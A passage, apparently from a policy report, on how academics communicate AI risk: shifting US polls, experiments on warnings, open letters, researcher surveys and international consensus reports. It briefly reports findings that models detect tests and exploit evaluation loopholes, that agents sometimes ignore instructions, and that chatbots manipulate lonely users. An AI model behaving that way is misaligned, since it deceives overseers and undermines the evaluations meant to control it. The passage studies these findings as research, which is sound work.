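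People could support both industry and federal funding, and the questions were about who should pay, not whom to believe. Many respondents may just have wanted companies to pay. The party differences fit that explanation, since Republicans favored industry funding over federal funding by 8 points and Democrats by only 2. The gap was also widest among people with little confidence in science, of whom 42% supported industry funding and 32% federal funding. A professor who responds to a question about company money by citing a government grant will probably reassure only some listeners.

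### How opinion has moved since 2025

American opinion of AI soured between 2025 and early 2026 and has changed less since then. Three pollsters asked the same questions more than once. Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll repeated questions from April 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) continued a yearly survey that began in 2023. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed mostly the same people twice in 2026 and compared the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

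| Pollster | View | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
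| Gallup | I trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's effect on the country will be negative | 42% (Feb.–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (Feb.–March 2026) | 68% (June–July 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | I oppose new data centers in my area | 49% (Feb.–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |

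Of the three Annenberg changes, only the one on data centers was too large to be easily explained by chance. Quinnipiac's harm figure was 53% in September 2026, about the same as in March.

The decline in opinion also looks smaller over a longer period. Gallup's 39% is close to the 40% it recorded in 2023, so opinion had improved for two years and then fell back. People under 30 are the exception. The share of them who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

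Much of the change in Quinnipiac's polling came from people who previously had no opinion. The share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points, but the share expecting more good than harm fell by only 4. The other 7 points came from a drop in the share who gave neither answer.

Opinion of AI may even have improved slightly in the autumn. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 46% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month before. A one-month change in a single poll could be mostly noise. In an AP-NORC poll from the same month, covered in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

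Support for regulation has changed less, partly because it was already high. It is also unusually bipartisan. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), which covers the February and March interviews, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little, as did 43% of people who expected AI's effects to be very positive. By September, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

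In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People readily express concern about almost any danger a pollster describes, so this result may not mean that researchers' warnings about extinction have succeeded. When Quinnipiac made respondents choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own.

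### What soured the public

Jobs, data centers, people's own experience with AI, publicized incidents and researchers' warnings could each have turned people against AI. Polls can't show which mattered most, but some of these came too late to explain all of the change. The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 and Coxon's resignation in September can't explain a rise that Quinnipiac had already measured in March.

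Worry about jobs best fits the timing of the rise in negative views of AI. The share of people expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points in Quinnipiac's polls, a larger increase than in the share expecting AI to do harm in their daily lives. The share of workers worried that AI could make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. In Gallup's survey, adults under 30 had the largest increases in both negative views of AI and expectations of job losses. But people who have turned against AI for some other reason may also start expecting it to destroy jobs.

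However, people are more anxious about privacy and the authenticity of information than about jobs. In a June 2026 Verasight survey, 33% felt a great deal of anxiety about each of these, compared with 19% for AI's effects on employment. Worries about jobs could still explain why opinion soured, because a worry can be widespread for years without changing opinion. Explaining the souring requires knowing which worries grew, and there is no comparable trend for privacy.

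Anger about data centers seems fairly separate from opinion of AI itself. Among the 1,241 people who answered both waves of Annenberg's survey, opposition to local data centers rose by more than 12 points in four months, while expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. Opposition to data centers among Republicans rose from 39% to 54%. Opponents polled by Quinnipiac gave mostly practical reasons. From a list of three, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use.

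Local benefits can also overcome opposition on those grounds. Morning Consult's respondents opposed a local data center by 47% to 34%, but supported one by 50% to 24% when it came with benefits such as lower electric bills, 500 local jobs and school funding. A safety researcher who counts data center opponents as allies could lose many of them if they are offered lower bills. But Annenberg's comparison covers only four months, and data centers may have done more to worsen opinion before it began.

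The evidence is mixed on whether personal experience with AI improves people's opinion of it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have positive effects on the country and 29% expected negative effects. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 9% expected positive effects and 54% negative. But opinion worsened while use was growing, and it worsened most among young people. Repeated wrong answers don't seem to explain the decline, because Quinnipiac found that people's trust in AI's answers was largely unchanged between April 2025 and March 2026.

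Incidents can only influence people who hear about them. In August 2026, the consultancy Engagious found that most members of its focus groups had never heard of the Hugging Face break-in, which AI researchers had been discussing for weeks. Stories about teenagers who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots reached far more people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that Google-style search data showed almost no interest in "AI regulation" until those stories appeared in August 2025. Quinnipiac's figures worsened over a period that includes that month.

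The evidence that researchers' warnings change public opinion is weak. Hinton, Bengio and others gave prominent warnings from 2023 onward, but the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% to 31% over the next two years. Opinion of AI in Navigator's poll also improved in the month after Coxon's warning. Warnings may still affect opinion indirectly, for example by giving reporters a way to explain an incident. But none of these polls asked people which warnings they had heard, so academics can't use them to claim credit for changes in opinion.

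### Does a warning change minds?

Survey experiments can test the effects of warnings more directly than polls can. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans the same kinds of questions before and after they read a packet of articles. Most of the 815 people in the analysis read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems. Half of these readers saw humanlike language, such as how models "think", while the other half saw versions in which the researchers had rewritten those phrases. Another 97 people read published articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons.

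The warnings changed readers' views substantially, but the humanlike language made little or no difference. Academics who argue over whether a model can "want" or "deceive" may be worrying about wording that hardly affects the public, at least after a single reading.

The experiment probably overstates how much a newspaper article can change opinions. The researchers paid participants $16.50 each and dropped anyone who failed a reading test. They also measured opinions only immediately afterward.

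Critics often object that talking about extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing, which would benefit the companies responsible. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter.

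The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the effect was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. It rose slightly in the first experiment. In the second, people who saw extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, which just missed statistical significance after correction. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. In every group, people remained more worried about immediate harms than about extinction.

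Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed supply of worry, but weaker evidence about institutions. Survey respondents can rate every danger highly, but a newspaper has one front page, a committee can hold only so many hearings, and grants for research on catastrophe may come at the expense of research on bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction diverts funding or regulators' attention.

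### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had about an hour to persuade an audience at Harvard, far longer than people spend reading a headline. He gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing might understand human values better.

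*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares survey answers from before and after an event that about 180 people attended. The 89 people who completed both surveys estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third of them raised their estimates, 7% lowered them and the rest did not change theirs.

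Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average increase of 12 percentage points. The average increase was 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to use the counterarguments, but two people are too few to need an explanation.

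The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a talk about human extinction, and its initial estimates were far above those in surveys of AI researchers. Even the newcomers were unusual, as only one of the 89 had never heard the argument before. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and they may have been the ones Soares failed to persuade. Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, without a control group or later follow-up, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel they should have changed their minds a little.

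Even with those weaknesses, the difference between newcomers and everyone else is believable, because people with little information have more to learn from a talk. For the same reason, the next speaker might change newcomers' minds back just as easily. Universities also deserve only part of the credit for the effect, since the speaker was a nonprofit's president, although an academic provided the questions and a university provided the hall.

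### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Academics hope the public trusts scientists enough that a warning from one would persuade more people than the same warning from someone else. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests this with a warning about AI's dangers. The closest experiment is about AI and the environment.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a message that AI was good for the environment, a message that it was bad, or no message. The messages came from either a scientist or a journalist. Everyone then rated AI's environmental impact from -100 to 100. People who read no message gave an average rating of 8.5.

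| Message | Change when a scientist gave it | Change when a journalist gave it |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | -28.4 | -30.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues found that the message made a large difference and the messenger almost none. The messenger clearly affected only one of the outcomes they measured, people's preference for a refrigerator with AI. They cite an earlier experiment on home heating, which compared four messengers and also found that only the content mattered.

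However, the journalist in this experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions had some scientific authority. The result suggests that a professor's message is only slightly less persuasive when a reporter passes it on. It doesn't show that a professor and an AI executive would be equally persuasive, particularly about a danger that the executive's company is creating. Few people also have strong loyalties about AI's electricity use, and the messenger may matter more on issues where many people do.

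Engagious also tested warnings from executives, but less rigorously. In late July 2026, it played messages to separate focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. The script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which made catastrophe seem much more plausible to the new groups.

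A real event may well persuade people better than a famous person's prediction. But Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script between the two rounds, and focus groups are too small to measure an effect precisely. Engagious apparently didn't test the same argument with professors in place of the executives, so it is unclear whether conservatives would have believed the professors.

### Agreement without urgency

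People can agree with a warning without acting on it. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, the research group behind much of *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Around 60% of the public was worried about losing control of AI, but respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

AI has become more prominent since then, as the November 2026 exit poll shows, though data centers probably account for part of that. Voters who do care may not know whom to vote for. Many of Navigator's respondents in October trusted neither party on AI or weren't sure which to trust. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Donald Trump, and respondents answered "about the same" most often for AI regulation, at 24%. This gives academics a chance to talk to both parties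 before opinions become fixed, but so far politicians risk little by ignoring academics.

Seismic and its partners also tested which messages might get people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes. Each person repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six themes.

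*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers several explanations. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how quickly an accelerating process can grow, and have trouble relating to dangers unlike anything in their lives. These explanations are plausible, but the test didn't check any of them. The test also measured which messages people preferred, so an extinction message could come last and still change some minds. Participants didn't have to sign or write anything.

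Messages about jobs scored highest, but they may not lead people to act. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but tended to treat retraining as their own responsibility, and rarely saw the threat to their jobs as a reason to take political action. Messages about children scored almost as well, and their scores varied less with the wording.

### Choosing what to say and whom to tell

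Warnings about extinction raise concern somewhat and don't seem to reduce concern about other harms, but they are a poor way to get most people to act. Academics who study loss of control therefore have no reason to avoid the subject, but they will probably do better if they start with something that has already happened.

Engagious recommends starting with current problems, then discussing the Hugging Face break-in, possible catastrophes and finally specific laws. Conservatives in its groups accepted specific measures more readily than the general idea of "more regulation." *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that people who saw AI as risky or knew more about it were more likely to support regulation, while trust in technology companies was not significantly associated with support. Explaining a danger may therefore build more support for regulation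 than attacking the companies' honesty, but a correlation can't show that either would change anyone's mind.

Popular themes such as job loss are especially risky for academics. A specialist in deceptive AI models has no special knowledge of the labor market, and an overconfident forecast about jobs would weaken the trust that gives people a reason to listen to the specialist. It could also win support for the wrong policy, because people who fear unemployment may want retraining or a ban on automation, neither of which would make a dangerous model easier to control. It is safer for a research group to discuss a present harm it has studied itself, such as chatbots that manipulate lonely users. That example leads naturally to the harder question of whether anyone can supervise such systems.

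Academics may not have to deliver the message themselves. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April. One paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million. If people respond to a journalist's account of research as they do to a scientist's, a professor could reach far more of them by helping a popular science channel than by starting a new one. But a sponsored video invites questions about who paid for it.

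People who haven't made up their minds are probably the most promising audience. Their opinions changed most at Harvard, and they account for much of the change in Quinnipiac's polls. They are also the least likely to attend a lecture on AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 24% of Americans had heard little or nothing about AI, as had 47% of those who hadn't used it in the past month. A university group that mostly addresses ticket buyers and online followers will keep reaching people who already agree with it.

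Heavy users need a different approach, since many of them like the products and trust the people who make them. A professor who tells them AI is useless will contradict their daily experience. Evidence about a specific failure in a model they use may be more convincing, although none of these experiments tested this.

Academics are well placed to find out whether their warnings work, because this kind of research is one of the few things they can do as well as a company. Hou and colleagues paid participants about $15,000 in total. For a similar sum, a university group could test its own warning under several speakers' names, ask people a month later what they remember, and count how many send a real letter to a legislator. If the effect is gone by then, or if people agree but nobody sends the letter, the group will know that its message isn't working before it spends years repeating it.

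## Speaking jointly through letters, surveys and reports

Reporters keep calling the same few professors, and politicians can dismiss any one professor's warning as a personal opinion. Researchers with little money can reduce both problems by signing joint statements. A postdoctoral researcher who signs next to Geoffrey Hinton shares in the attention he gets, and Hinton looks less alone in his views. Signing takes a few minutes and doesn't require a press office. But signatories can't adjust the wording, and readers may assume they agree with everyone else on the list.

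Academics can speak jointly through open letters, surveys of the profession and consensus reports, in which many experts state what the evidence shows and where they disagree.

| | Open letter | Survey of researchers | Consensus report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A website and a few organizers | Months of staff time | Dozens of writers, a secretariat and many reviewers |
| Time needed | Days or weeks | Months, sometimes almost two years | Three months to a year |
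| Main audience | Press and public | Other researchers, sometimes the press | Governments |
| What it can prove | That named people endorse a text | How opinion divides among those who answer | What a broad group of experts accepts |

### Three open letters

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk were early signatories. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports that the letter drew heavy press coverage and more than 30,000 signatures. Russell's list of media items suggests that it also helped individual academics get into the news.

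No leading company paused. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, within four months of signing. The letter may have made regulation easier to discuss, but ChatGPT's popularity and Hinton's departure from Google that spring could have had the same effect.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It didn't propose a pause or any other measure, so people who disagreed about what to do could still sign. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. News organizations around the world covered the statement.

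About a week later, the British government announced that it would host an international summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park that November. It is unclear whether the statement prompted this decision, because the prime minister had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis six days before they signed it, and the summit may already have been under discussion.

The Future of Life Institute asked for much more in October 2025, when it called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the first day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more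 than 50,000, and the Future of Life Institute eventually reported almost 65,000, including eight Nobel laureates and researchers from four leading AI companies.

The organizers had recruited signatories from well beyond universities, including Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. This made the statement hard to dismiss as the work of one political side, but the academics had to share the coverage. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry before Hinton, a Nobel laureate.

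The institute released a poll with the statement, and its president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, overstated the result. He said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The 95% included everyone except the 5% who supported the status quo of unregulated development. Only 64% thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. That was still a large majority, so an academic had little to gain by exaggerating it.

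Congress had not passed such a ban by December 2026. The institute later started a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI safety rules and joined a wider coalition. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists endorsements from the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. These groups have members who vote, but any influence the coalition gains will be hard to attribute to academics.

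### Whose influence the letters show

The extinction statement of May 2023 is the best known of the three but probably the weakest evidence of academic influence. Academics had warned about extinction for years with less effect. The statement was news because the people building the technology now agreed with them, so the executives' signatures may account for most of the attention.

The executives also risked little by signing a sentence that contained no specific demands on them. Bristow and colleagues observe that talk of existential risk even has commercial value for AI companies. But this doesn't show that the executives were insincere, and some of them may have got the idea of existential risk from academics. If so, the academics influenced a few executives rather than the public.

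Company employees have since shown that they can organize letters without professors. In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development, in case automated AI research began to move too fast. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anca Dragan, the Berkeley professor who had moved to Google. Her signature now added to the companies' authority rather than a university's.

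OpenAI and Anthropic responded favorably within a day, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). This required little of them for the moment, because the employees had asked for the ability to slow down, not an actual slowdown. Even so, no letter led by academics seems to have received such a quick response from the companies it concerned.

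Academics also kept writing letters. In August, Stanford's Digital Economy Lab published a statement urging governments to prepare for economic upheaval, signed by more than 200 economists and AI experts, 16 of them Nobel laureates. Staff of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also signed it, according to 凤凰网's *AI带来的最大风险，200位AI专家及经济学家联名警告* (2026). In September, 42 Fellows and Foreign Members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, sent its president a letter titled *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) covered it the next day. In October, 400 AI scientists asked for an international body to oversee the most powerful models, according to Amprazis's *Συναγερμός από 400 κορυφαίους επιστήμονες* (2026).

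With a new letter every month, each one is less newsworthy. Politicians may also be paying more attention to insiders. In November, a congresswoman quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) didn't mention professors when she asked how many more "engineers and scientists at the world's leading AI companies" would have to warn Congress before it regulated the industry.

An open letter also can't show how common a view is. Readers can't tell from the mathematicians' 42 signatures how many fellows the organizers approached or how many refused, and most of the 65,000 people who signed the superintelligence statement were not experts. Finding out what AI researchers think requires surveying a sample of them.

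### What AI researchers say when asked

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London analyzed answers from 4,260 AI researchers. They believe theirs is the largest survey of the field. They identified 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a public preprint site between January 2020 and February 2024, then emailed a random sample of 99,516 and offered no payment.

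The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% of those invited finished it, and 4.3% were included in the analysis. People who care about AI's social effects were probably more likely to answer. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organizations, so the results mainly reflect academic opinion. The survey was in English, which may help explain why only 8% of those who gave a country worked in China.

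Respondents were much more optimistic than the British public, whose answers came from separate surveys in 2023.

| View | AI researchers | British public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries, though O'Donovan and colleagues found no major differences between British respondents and the rest. The two groups agreed far more about harms, and both chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as the three most important. A professor who talks about any of these is therefore raising a concern the public already has.

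Many surveyed researchers disagreed with how AI companies behave. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Two-thirds wanted the people who create AI systems to be responsible for their effects, and a majority thought industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. Industry researchers and academics gave similar answers to some of these questions, with 43% of industry researchers and 47% of academics saying companies should need a creator's explicit permission to train on their work. Industry researchers were more likely than academics to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. The survey therefore suggests that researchers' views differ from company policy, but that academics and industry researchers differ only slightly from each other.

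Only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what one thing worried them most about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues present this, their most quotable result, as a corrective to the prominence of extinction in the media. But only 10.6% named even the most common worry, malicious use. The team also counted closely related answers separately, such as "alignment and control" (4%) and "advanced AI" (2%). Adding those, along with general fears about safety and human disempowerment, would raise the share to at most 12%, which is still a minority but as large as any other group of worries on the list except misuse.

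Researchers who name something else as their biggest worry may also think that extinction is possible. An earlier survey asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 to estimate the probability of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, put it at 10% or more. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey treats researchers as forecasters with special knowledge and hides their uncertainty. The objection is reasonable, because someone who has never thought about extinction can still type a number. But their own open question doesn't record worries that rank second. Advocates can therefore cite a real survey for either 3% or 51%.

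The results are also old, because O'Donovan and colleagues collected the answers in June and July 2024 but didn't publish them until March 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so they can't show how much opinion has changed, but anyone who cites the 3% figure should say that it dates from 2024.

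### The International AI Safety Report

A consensus report can explain why experts disagree, which signatures and survey percentages cannot. The best known in this field is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit requested. Bengio chairs it. The British government commissions it, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and the UK AI Security Institute provides much of the secretariat.

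The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February. More than 30 people wrote it. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A combined draft then went to an advisory panel with members nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. It also went to a group of senior researchers, including Hinton and Russell, and to reviewers from civil society and 18 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers considered the comments but kept full control of the text, so no company or government could veto a finding.

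This arrangement puts academics in an unusually strong position, because companies have to comment on a draft that other people control. But academics share the credit with others, since 11 of the 24 people listed in the writing group gave a university as their affiliation. Most of the rest worked at nonprofits and think tanks, such as Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

Bengio and colleagues report that safety testing before release has become harder, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, though most such measures remained voluntary. The report doesn't recommend any policy, but it describes an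 "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers, who may adopt ineffective rules if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof.

Avoiding recommendations helps a report get support from governments that disagree, but it also leaves them nothing specific to adopt or reject. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and the British minister said it would feature at India's AI summit that month. The Australian Government published the report on an official web page, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, first posted for the previous edition), and named the scientist who represented Australia on the advisory panel. California's 2025 expert report on AI policy cites the first edition. These examples show that officials noticed and used the report, but they don't show that it changed any law.

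The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, is not among the 29 countries. According to the Equitable Futures blog post *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, the US declined to back the 2026 edition. American academics still helped write it, but they can't tell Congress that their own government endorsed it.

An annual report also goes out of date quickly. The February edition said AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but agents can now complete far longer ones. The team has published shorter updates between editions, which partly solves the problem.

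### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed 40 members the following February. The vote to appoint them was 117 to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained and complained that the panel's Russian member managed a leading state-owned bank.

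The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July, three months after first meeting. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. Minkara notes that its members come from companies, governments and civil society as well as universities. They serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from governments or anyone else. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic funder, contributed money or other help.

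The panel covers human rights, jobs, child safety and the uneven distribution of AI's benefits as well as catastrophic risk. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. It presented the report at a meeting of governments in Geneva a few days later, and the next report is due for a meeting in New York in May 2027. The Geneva meeting gave the panel an audience, but it isn't evidence that any country changed its policy.

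The two reports agree on much, including the evidence dilemma. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Bengio led both, and two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. The shared leadership also allows a critic who distrusts Bengio to dismiss both reports.

### How academics disagree

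Researchers who study harms such as biased hiring software were among the pause letter's harshest critics. They thought it gave too much attention to speculative dangers and too little to what companies were already doing. Bristow and colleagues trace many of the arguments between these critics and safety researchers to a disagreement about how likely people are to build AI systems they can't control. Most safety researchers think it will eventually happen if progress continues. Their critics consider it unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future, so they think spending money to prevent it takes money away from people whom AI is harming now.

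Safety researchers reply that their critics rarely give good reasons for dismissing the danger. Experiments have found little sign that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms, but that doesn't address the complaint about grants and regulators' time.

Despite their arguments, the two sides both distrust companies' promises and support many of the same rules, as Bristow and colleagues point out. Both also speak jointly. *Affirming the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI* is an open letter whose signatories all have a doctorate or a post at an academic institution. The *International AI Safety Report* may have made cooperation harder in 2026, when it stopped covering bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. It left these subjects partly to the UN panel, but researchers who study them could reasonably conclude that "safety" no longer included their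 work.

Other academics reject extinction risk altogether, or think it too remote to guide policy. Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has dismissed the risk for years. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread gradually. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares attending a conference on such dangers to attending a service of someone else's faith. Researchers in a field that recruits people who already share its worries need to hear such criticism occasionally.

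Safety researchers also disagree among themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety* describes interviews with 17 of them in 2023 and 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes control of the world, and two explicitly rejected it. Some thought campaigning for a pause had been a mistake. The sample was small and left out the influential Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but the disagreement within it shows that a letter can make a field look more united than it is.

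### Choosing a professor

When academics disagree in public, politicians can pick whichever one supports what they already wanted to do. A committee that hears one professor for a bill and another against it may conclude that the science is unsettled, even if nine in ten of their colleagues agree with one of them. Casper and colleagues warn that demanding a high standard of evidence before regulating can lead governments to neglect some risks, citing tobacco as a precedent. Opponents of regulation may be able to delay a law by keeping the scientific argument going, even if they never win it.

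A reader's comment on a blog post by Leicht quotes a history that describes a similar split among experts in the American debate over banning nuclear tests. Scientists who wanted a ban relied on their expertise, but equally qualified scientists, led by the physicist Edward Teller, questioned whether a ban was feasible or useful. According to the history, the disagreement weakened the case for the ban and the public's image of scientists as objective. The Senate still approved a limited ban in 1963, so a treaty can pass even when experts are divided.

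*But experts don't all agree about the risks*, a page on the website for Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the disagreement is itself a bad sign. Nearly every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that nuclear war could be catastrophic, whereas AI researchers are building something powerful without agreeing on the basics. This is a fair point about how immature the field is. But experts would also disagree if the danger were imaginary and only some of them recognized that, so their disagreement doesn't show the public which side is right.

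If academics tried to hide their differences, critics would probably find them, since researchers argue on X every day. A professor who signed a confident statement and then expressed doubts on a podcast would make the other signatories look dishonest too. The public trusts scientists partly because it expects them to say what they think, and enforced unanimity would put that trust at risk. Unanimity also might not lead to action. David Krueger, a researcher interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, pointed out that scientists have agreed about climate change for decades without getting effective coordinated action.

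The consensus reports offer a better model. The UN panel describes its text as a "broad consensus" and doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. Kapoor helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, and Narayanan was a senior adviser to it, as were Hinton and Russell, who are far more worried than Kapoor and Narayanan. They can keep disagreeing about what will happen by 2035 and still accept the same statement about the present, such as that models can now often recognize a test. When people with such different views accept a statement, a politician will have trouble finding a professor to deny it.

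Britain's representative asked the UN panel to publish its rules for handling differences of opinion, which would also help outsiders check whether a dissenting member had a fair hearing. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that the field's own researchers build consensus through NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that received over 25,000 submissions in 2025. A conference could poll its members on specific statements every year and publish the minority's reasons along with the result. Lawmakers would then know whether most of the field, or very few in it, agreed with a professor testifying before them.

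## Advising lawmakers while companies lobby

A professor who testifies to a congressional committee gives a five-minute statement, answers questions and leaves, while a company's lobbyist can keep talking to the committee's staff until the bill passes or fails. Academics still visibly influenced at least one important law, California's AI safety act of 2025, although legislators left out some of their recommendations.

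### How expertise reaches a law

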